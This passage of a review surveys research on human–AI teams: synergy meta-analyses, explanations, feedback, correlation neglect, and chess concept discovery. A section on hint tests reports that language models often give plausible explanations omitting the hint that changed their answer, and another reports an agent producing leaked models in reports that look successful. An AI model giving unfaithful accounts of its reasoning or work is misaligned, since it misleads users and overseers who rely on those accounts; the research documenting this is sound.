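Explanations made no significant difference to synergy, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into both and more into dividing the work between people and AI. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 was not clearly different from zero. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, averaged 0.19, also not clearly different from zero, while tasks with a fixed set of options averaged −0.27.

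The pooled average can mislead because almost all the variation between results came from real differences between the studies, not from chance. Accuracy is also not always the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a hospital or court might sensibly keep a person involved who prevents rare but very serious errors, even if that person slightly lowers average accuracy.

### The part that explanations contribute

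Vaccaro and colleagues compared human–AI pairs with the human alone and the AI alone, so their main figures don't measure what an explanation adds to an AI's advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) measures this directly, using 33 studies in which separate groups of people sorted cases into categories. People with explained AI advice scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than people who had the AI's advice without explanations (0.01 to 0.16).

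Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations scores higher than about 54% of people without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

The true benefit of explanations may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, mainly by whether the researchers had documented how they assigned people to groups, whether they had excluded participants afterwards and whether they had reported all their results. The gain from adding explanations to AI advice was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. The gain over no help at all did not shrink in the same way and was 0.62 in the low-risk studies, so only the benefit of adding explanations is in doubt.

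The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions, which in Haag's grouping include heatmaps, had an average effect of 0.11, and showing people similar cases had an average effect of 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change, averaged −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically significant, and the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Haag's preferred account is that an explanation helps when its form fits the task. For example, a worker looking for a faulty component can use a mark on a picture straight away, while a list of hypothetical changes would slow the search. The pooled studies did not measure this fit, so the account remains a conjecture.

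Haag also excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them with the next one. This made the remaining studies easier to compare, but it left out teaching, one of the more plausible uses of an explanation.

### Learning the right answer afterwards

A forager who uses the mushroom app may notice that the heatmap sometimes highlights the basket. This means little on the first day. But if a mycologist checks the finds every evening, the forager can learn that the app is often wrong when the heatmap highlights the basket and usually right when it highlights the stem.

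Researchers call that verdict outcome feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 studies and found that only ten had provided it. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants finished without learning how good the unfamiliar AI was.

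The team then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback and explanations. The estimates without explanations come from the supplement to their preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges in which the true average probably lies, given the model.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
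|---|---|---|
| AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Pairs given explanations but no feedback did worse than their better member, and this is the only estimate clearly different from zero. Pairs given both seem to have done better than their better member, but the interval includes zero. The difference between these two estimates is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, so feedback was probably associated with higher synergy when people had explanations. Without explanations, feedback made no discernible difference.

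This supports the idea that people need to test an explanation against results before they can use it, but the evidence is thin. The estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 of the 370 comparisons. The preprint lists only five publications that offered both feedback and explanations, on tasks such as predicting reoffending and classifying pictures of leaves. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each of Vaccaro's other factors to the model. The direction of the results never changed, but this check cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

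These figures could also understate the benefit. Most studies reported a single average over the whole session, which mixes answers given before people had learned anything with later ones. In three studies with data for each answer, people gradually learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, provided the task offered usable signs of when to follow it.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A factory can test a circuit board the same day, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a spot was cancer, and may never hear about a patient who went elsewhere. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. All 370 comparisons came from experiments in artificial settings, conducted before July 2023. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), it is still unclear how far the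 findings apply to chatbots.

### Two baselines for an explanation

Haag found a small gain from explanations when comparing people who had explained advice with people who had unexplained advice or none. Berger and colleagues compared the human–AI pair with its better member and found that explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy, meaning that the pair did worse than that member alone. The results are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

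Suppose people score 70 alone, 80 with an AI's advice, and 81 with its advice and explanations, while the AI alone scores 85. The explanations add one point, and advice and explanations together add 11, but people still score four points below the AI. A reader who saw only that four-point gap might wrongly conclude that explanations do harm.

The −0.31 in Berger's table therefore doesn't show that explanations made people perform worse. The estimate for unexplained advice without feedback is higher, at −0.14, but the intervals overlap and the two estimates come partly from different studies. If the studies with explanations used stronger AIs, their synergy would be lower even if the explanations had no effect.

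The positive estimate needs the same caution, because a human–AI pair can outperform both the person and the AI working alone for reasons unrelated to the explanation. One of the five publications behind the estimate is a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants classified reviews and answered law-school admissions test questions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper as evidence that explanations may increase over-reliance.

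### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues study another reason good advice can fail to help. A doctor and an AI often look at the same evidence. A doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent counts the shared evidence twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia. A laboratory test then favors pneumonia by three to one, but the doctor's examination favors no pneumonia by four to one. Together, these give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of pneumonia, so the doctor decides against that diagnosis. An AI that has seen only the laboratory test then reports a 75% chance. The doctor already knew the test result, so the report should not change the estimate. But a doctor who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by three again, gets 9 to 4, or 69%, and diagnoses pneumonia.

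Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a November paper from the same group, turn this into a model. They express evidence as the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A$$

where ℓ_H is the person's own evidence, ℓ_A is the AI's and β is the person's trust in the AI. The doctor above had a β of 1. With a β of 0.25, the same doctor would have ended up just below 50% and kept the right conclusion. Too little trust can therefore protect people who don't notice the overlap.

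In the model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The AI can make a person who ignores this overlap less accurate only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which is one half when the person fully trusts the AI (β = 1). The AI must also be weak enough that its new information doesn't make up for the double counting.

Suppose someone is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of its evidence. By the model's formulas, an AI that is right 65% of the time would reduce this person's accuracy to about 75%. The AI would have to be right about 74% of the time to help, and above about 77% it would do better alone. If the person had only 30% of the AI's evidence, the pair would do better than either alone for any AI that is right up to about 86% of the time. The direct harm is small in this example, but a high overlap in evidence leaves almost no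 room for synergy.

WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's press release, presents the harm from double counting as a key finding, but this harm is a result of the model and was not found in the paper's data. Kong and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment, ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first on their own, then again after using one of two language models, and their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for the stronger model, GPT-4o, and 13% for the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b. The workers gave the AI about 0.285 of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust the overlap would have to exceed 86% before double counting could hurt them. The data also ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but did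 not show how much of it they noticed.

The main problem was again too little trust. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4%. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question to pick the likelier answer. The rule picked GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. For Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The team thinks this is because workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

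The participants were online workers and the models were from 2024, so overlap may matter more elsewhere. Amin and colleagues point to a 2023 study in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they knew. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher also reports that people fail to allow for the overlap, and suggests building AI tools with this in mind. For example, developers could train an AI to concentrate on what its users tend to miss.

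Explanations might help here too. If the AI's report had listed the laboratory test as its only evidence, the doctor could have seen that the report added nothing new. Neither MIT paper tests this. A heatmap over the part of an X-ray that a radiologist has already studied might instead make a repeated opinion look like confirmation.

### Making people think first

Several designs try to change how people combine the AI's answer with their own. The simplest makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they think for themselves first. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, and a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues reported that they can reduce over-reliance. According to the preprint by Berger and colleagues, people answered first in 114 of the 370 comparisons in Vaccaro's collection and saw the AI's advice while deciding in 236.

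Answering first doesn't ensure synergy. All seven of Campagner's clinical studies used this order, and four failed to show synergy. In those four, the clinicians mostly stuck to their first answers, and committing to an answer may encourage that. The ChatBench workers also answered first and trusted the AI too little. In the heart-sound experiment described by Neely, physicians who had to form an opinion first did worse than the others once the AI had broken down completely. Cognitive forcing is a remedy for people who accept too much of the AI's advice, so before adopting it a hospital would need to know whether its staff accept too much or too little. None of these studies compared the same people and AI with and without the requirement in a way that would settle its effect on synergy.

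A formula can also combine independent first answers. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes a method that weights the person's and the machine's judgments by confidence. The combination can outperform both, even when the AI is the stronger of the two. Berger and colleagues regard this statistical synergy as well documented. It suggests that people often have useful information that the AI lacks, and that much of it is lost when they decide for themselves whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's. Explanations play no part in a decision made by formula.

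Other designs change what the AI displays. Campagner and colleagues warn that explanations can persuade people to defer to the machine, and prefer displays that show how reliable a particular answer is. The MIT press release suggests a warning for when the AI and the radiologist agree, a case most designs don't address. If a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as proof, the screen could show how uncertain the AI's answer is and prompt them to look for other evidence.

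Campagner and colleagues take a more radical proposal from Tim Miller, in which the AI stops recommending answers. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the person names the possibilities and the system sets out the evidence for and against each one. A mushroom app of this kind might list the egg-yellow cap as evidence for a chanterelle and the rotting wood as evidence against it. For the jack-o'-lantern, it would list the wood in favour and the pale flesh against. The forager could check each item against the specimen but would still have to decide. Because there is no verdict to accept or reject, the counts of corrected and spoiled answers no longer apply directly. A trial would have to compare the forager's accuracy using this app with their accuracy using a version that gives plain recommendations. Campagner's seven cases all used an AI that gave a verdict, so they provide no evidence on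 whether evaluative AI works better.

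## Language models that explain their own answers

Heatmaps and Shapley values come from methods that someone applies to a finished model. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also produce an explanation of its own answer when a user asks for one, in sentences a layperson can read. But the model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, as a likely continuation of what came before, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

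In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is whether people find it coherent and understandable, and its utility, which is whether it helps them do what they want to do. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a chat assistant might say it identified a mushroom as a chanterelle "because of the blunt ridges on the stem" when it actually relied on the basket in the photograph. The explanation misstates how the assistant reached its answer, but it still helps a forager because it can be checked against the mushroom. A forager who looks at the stem and finds thin gills will throw the mushroom away.

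### Visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether such explanations improve people's decisions. Their first two experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person sees eight panels of shapes that follow hidden rules and picks the missing ninth from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved up to 16 puzzles each. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and they could change their answer after each step. For half of the session, the explanations were a few lines of reasoning by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for the other half they were occlusion heatmaps from a network built for these puzzles. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

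| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

All of the improvement came from the AI's answer. The explanation made the students more confident but not more accurate, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, they chose the correct panel 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. With only 27 students, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

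The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student did ten difficult puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students working alone scored 24.6%. Of the four groups with AI help, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI gave to each option. These four groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

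The groups seemed to differ more in how often they caught the AI's mistakes. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for students with probabilities. The differences among the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), so this is at most weak evidence that fluent text hides errors. The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, which would make the comparison hard to interpret even with more students.

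Cohen, Feng and Bloch made stronger claims in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper. They described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise people's confidence and reliance without reliably improving their accuracy. They also wrote that explanations in the puzzle task substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from AI errors, and that showing probabilities worked significantly better. The revised paper omits the phrase and the claims about error recovery and probabilities. It still reports that confidence rose without a rise in accuracy, but only for the puzzles.

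### Logic questions

The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question gives a short argument and asks, for example, which statement would weaken it. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six of the ten right.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
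|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped a great deal. Students who read them relied on the AI more appropriately, following more of its right answers and correcting more of its wrong ones. For every ten questions, they corrected about 1.9 of the AI's four mistakes and got wrong about 0.65 of the six it had answered correctly, a net gain of 1.25 answers over the AI alone. Students who saw only the AI's answer corrected 1.1 of its mistakes and got wrong 2.25 of the six, so they did worse than the AI alone.

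The gain in accuracy was clearly significant, but the gain in catching errors is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both. Two different measures are unlikely to produce identical statistics, so one may be a copying error. Even with explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The students beat the AI's 60%, but the experiment had no group working alone, so it can't show whether they did better than they would have without the AI.

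The two sets of explanations differed in more than their source, so the comparison does not show that a language model explains logic better than an expert does. ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, describing what it meant and how it related to the argument. Students who saw these descriptions could compare the options, much as they could with Miller's evaluative AI. The expert explanations came from an older study whose researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, a student in the expert group could therefore read a careful argument for the wrong answer.

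### The cost of checking

One proposed reason why explanations would help with logic questions but not with visual puzzles is that people check an AI's answer only when checking takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is often a choice of this kind rather than an unavoidable bias.

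A simplified version of their argument fits in one line. Let *q* be the AI's accuracy, *b* the value of a right answer and *v* the cost of checking, and suppose that checking always leads to the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth *qb* on average, and checking it is worth *b* − *v*. Checking therefore pays when

$$v < (1-q)\,b$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth £1, people should check an answer only when the effort costs them less than 20p. An explanation therefore changes whether a sensible person checks only if it brings that cost from above 20p to below it. Cutting the cost from 50p to 5p does this, but cutting it from 50p to 40p doesn't, and neither does cutting it from 10p to 5p, because the person would have checked anyway. For an AI that is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to 2p, so explanations have to become easier to check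 as systems improve.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by asking participants which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no difference in the smallest mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected a benefit. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more work to use than a highlighted path because people had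 to translate the words into movements through the maze.

The same difficulty could account for Cohen's results. A written explanation of a RAVEN puzzle describes shapes, and the reader has to match each phrase to the right panel. A comment on an LSAT option uses the same language as the question, so the reader can compare them directly. Cohen and colleagues suggest this, but the two tasks also used different models and different kinds of explanation, and they did not measure how hard either explanation was to check. Without such a measure, it is too tempting to assume that explanations were easy to check whenever they helped.

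*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a harder test. Participants classified beer and book reviews or answered LSAT questions, with about 100 people in each group. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Everyone who had AI help saw how confident the AI was, and some groups also saw explanations. These were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews, and for the LSAT questions they were short arguments by experts, which are the source of Cohen's expert explanations.

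In all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explaining only the AI's preferred answer tended to help when that answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy for beer reviews and LSAT questions but raised it by 5% for book reviews, where people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes.

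This fits the account based on effort, because an argument for an answer doesn't make the answer much easier to check. Someone who reads an argument for option C still has to work through the original passage to check it. Participants also learned the correct answer after each decision, but this feedback did not give explanations an advantage over a simple confidence score in these tasks.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only insofar as they let a person verify that an answer is correct, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any method of explanation. A maze is an exception because a person can check that the proposed path avoids every wall, whereas no written explanation of an X-ray can prove that a patient has pneumonia. If this is right, better explanation methods will help most in tasks where an answer is hard to find but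 easy to confirm, which excludes many medical and legal decisions.

### Used cars and fact-checking

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which tested explanations in a task where they offered little to verify. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each car from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose advertisements so that it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its written reasons.

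People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when the AI gave reasons and 69.9% of the time when it didn't. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised overall accuracy slightly, mainly because people agreed more with an AI that was usually right. The most accurate group was right 66.9% of the time and would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

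Some participants also saw two separate judgments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. When these agreed, people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They overruled 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the agreement. The researchers had designed the task so that the AI was no more accurate when the two judgments agreed. Both judgments came from the same model, so relying more on the advice when they agreed is like the doctor counting shared evidence twice. Drawing on Fok's argument, Mishra and colleagues interpret the explanations as describing how the system had reached its advice without giving new evidence about the car.

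Other studies found a similar pattern. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 257 medical students and found that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so explanations would reduce average accuracy only if they lowered it by more than 17 points on the cases the AI got wrong, though a hospital might care more about a few dangerous mistakes than about the average. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment with people screening entries to a social-impact competition run by MIT Solve. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve the outcome.

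Another approach is to give people the evidence itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess a language model's verdicts on eight disputed claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They could also click to open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page.

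Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change either figure. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that linked to outside sources. Putting the documents on the same page may have made checking easy enough that more people did it. The experiment can't confirm this because every group had the documents.

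Participants who received a written explanation were less likely to open all the documents. Between 55 and 57% did so, compared with 83% of those without one. Skipping documents saves time if the explanation summarises them correctly, but otherwise the reader has missed the only source that could have revealed the problem. Some participants also judged the documents poorly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and these participants treated a document as more credible simply because it contained statistics.

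### Testing explanations with planted hints

None of these experiments tested whether the language model's explanations were faithful. This may hardly matter for an LSAT question, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on how the model produced it. It matters more when the reader wants to know about the model. For example, a model asked to rank job applicants could favour men but explain each choice by work experience. The explanations would hide this bias even if everything they said about experience were true.

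For heatmaps, researchers can replace a network's weights with random numbers and see whether the picture changes. For written explanations, a common test plants a hint instead:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "I think it's B, but I'd like to know what you think."
3. Select the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
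4. Read its explanation for each of these answers and record whether it mentions the hint.

The tester knows what probably caused the model to switch answers, just as Jabbour's team knew that its pneumonia score depended on age. If the model switches to B and then justifies B using only the facts of the question, its explanation omits the decisive reason for the switch.

Models sometimes change their answers at random, so testers need to account for this. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, it switches to the hinted option 22 times and to the other two options 4 times in total, or about twice each. This suggests that about 2 of the 22 switches were also random and the hint caused the other 20. If 5 explanations mention the hint, the model was faithful in about 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer.

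In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the prompt began with worked examples whose right answer was always option A. These biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models almost never mentioned the biases in their explanations and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

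Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out information that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added six kinds of hint to questions, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both were more faithful than older models without such reasoning.

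These rates come from tests of particular models and hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and companies have since changed their models and training, so the rates may be too high or too low for the models people use in late 2026. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without much written reasoning. On a problem that requires many steps, a model may need to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, and that reasoning would then be more likely to include the steps that mattered.

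The test can show that an explanation is incomplete because it leaves out a decisive hint, but it can't show that an explanation mentioning the hint is otherwise faithful. Researchers also measure faithfulness in other ways, such as altering a step in the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. These measures need testing too, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for examining how reliable they are.

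Another response is to base the explanation on a measurement. For one group in Warren's study, a separate procedure first found the phrases in the claim and the documents that had most affected the model's certainty. The model then had to describe how those phrases agreed or conflicted. This ties the explanation to an aspect of the model's behaviour, but the result can be hard to read. For the windmill claim, the explanation listed a fragment, "expended to", as a reason for lower certainty. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused", and the group relied on the AI no more appropriately than the others did.

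### Asking follow-up questions

A language model can respond to almost any question about its answers, in the user's own terms, whereas MYCIN could answer only WHY and HOW questions and a heatmap cannot answer any. A doctor can ask about one laboratory value, and a patient can ask for the same explanation without the jargon. The user can also correct the model, which would meet the demand from researchers who study human–machine teams that explanations go in both directions.

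Some evidence suggests that discussion helps. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave their views on separate aspects of a decision and discussed their disagreements with the system. These participants relied on the system more appropriately than people who received ordinary explanations. In a programming course, students who asked an AI for explanations or guidance later got higher exam grades than students who asked it for full solutions, though this could be because keen students both ask better questions and do better in exams.

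Users need to know whether an explanation is a record of what the system did or newly generated text. When a doctor typed HOW, MYCIN looked up the rule it had used. When a forager asks a chat assistant whether the basket affected its answer, the assistant generates new text, which can be as unfaithful as its first explanation. The question may also act as a hint. The models Turpin tested changed their answers to suit a user's opinion, so asking "Are you sure it isn't a jack-o'-lantern?" could change the identification without adding any evidence.

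It is safer for the forager to ask about the mushroom than to ask how the model reached its answer. If the forager asks how to tell the two species apart, the assistant can suggest cutting the specimen open, and the colour of the flesh is better evidence than another paragraph of explanation. The forager can also crop the basket out of the photograph and send it again. If the answer changes, the basket mattered, whatever the explanation said. Both are easy checks that don't rely on the model's account of its own reasoning.

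### Professionals who delegated a data analysis

A language model's work is harder to check when the model does a whole task. An AI agent can plan a task, write and run programs, and produce a finished report that may contain hundreds of decisions its user never saw. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use such an agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers.

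Each participant had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not show who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute for that information and be clear about its limits. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Working on its own, the agent made a mistake called label leakage. It might, for example, define employees as likely to leave if they work long hours and have few meetings, and then train a model to predict that label from their hours and meetings. The model scores above 90% because it has relearned the definition, so the score doesn't measure how well it predicts who actually leaves. The finished report still looks complete and successful because the score is so high.

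Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of these models had the leak. None of those 11 participants noticed it, even though they included four of the eight people the researchers classed as experts based on self-rated skills. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the problem.

The researchers also scored participants' answers to five questions about what they had built, such as which facts the model used and how it defined a leaver. Experts averaged 51% and the other participants 22%. The seven people who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood it least. Two designers handed in complete reports but could not answer any question correctly.

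The scoring may partly explain the trade-off. Participants seem not to have lost marks for failing to explain steps they had not reached, so those who built less had less to understand. Ma and colleagues excluded two people who had hardly started, but that would not remove the effect entirely. They present their findings as ideas for larger studies because the sample was small, the study covered only one company and the time limit was short. People with better understanding also wrote somewhat more valid reports, but the difference was not significant.

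How people used the agent still gives some idea of what understanding requires. In all seven sessions that ended in understanding, people either asked the agent questions or reviewed its work critically and told it what to change. The four people who reviewed its work this way were all experts, and they first broke the problem into small steps. One data scientist began with a simple model so that a person could follow it, and planned to give the agent more freedom later.

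Asking the agent to check itself was less effective. One designer asked it whether the finished work met all the requirements, and an engineer had several agents criticise one another. Both ended with complete reports, but neither found the leak. Two designers carefully read most of what the agent wrote, yet each ended with a report that scored only 38% for validity. One of them said she didn't understand it and couldn't really pick out problems, but would keep reading.

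A second exercise, without AI, showed the same limit. Participants reviewed a flawed analysis. More than half caught most of the errors visible in the text, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. For example, all 20 participants missed an error where the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which means practically no relationship, and then discussed what a negative relationship would imply.

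People who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session felt more confident in the result, but their reports were no more complete or valid. Seven of the 12 non-experts supervised the agent less closely than they had said they would, and none supervised it more closely.

Ma and colleagues suggest that agents should work in smaller steps, stop for the user's approval and point out what needs checking. That would make each check easier, but the study did not test this approach, and a user without the relevant knowledge may approve every step. One designer spent the whole session asking the agent good questions, such as what it means for the data to end before some employees have left. By the end he had built almost nothing, and he could not recall the details of what he had learned.

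## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

The designer who spent a whole session questioning an AI agent was a beginner, and an expert could have checked what the agent told him. No chess player can check a top program this way, because programs have long been stronger than any human. A grandmaster who disagrees with one is usually wrong, so an explanation that only helped her overrule it would be of little use. But an explanation could also teach her something to use in her own games, where she has to play without the program.

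Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas missing from human chess, turned them into puzzles and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four found its moves more often. The experiment can't show whether they had learned the particular ideas or a more general lesson about how AlphaZero plays.

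### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to play out many possible continuations and selects the line with the best prospects.

As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One layer Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384 of them, so each position corresponds to a point in a 16,384-dimensional space. The team defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player or program can pass on to another, and represents it as a direction in this space. The further a position lies in that direction, the more of the concept it contains.

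An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had shown that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. That method works only for concepts that people can already name. To find unnamed ones, Schut and colleagues compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected. If a concept lay behind the choice, the positions along the chosen line should contain more of it:

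$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here *v* is the concept's direction, *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for a rejected line, and *T* is the number of moves compared. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The inequality reverses for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

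Suppose the network produced only two numbers for each position:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| After two moves | (4, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |

A direction of all zeros would satisfy the inequality without meaning anything, so this example also requires the chosen line to lead by at least 1. The direction (1, 1) works, with leads of 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 4 = 6. The direction (0.5, 0) also works, with a lead of 1 each time, and its entries total 0.5 instead of 2. No working direction has a smaller total, so the procedure picks (0.5, 0), which ignores the second activation.

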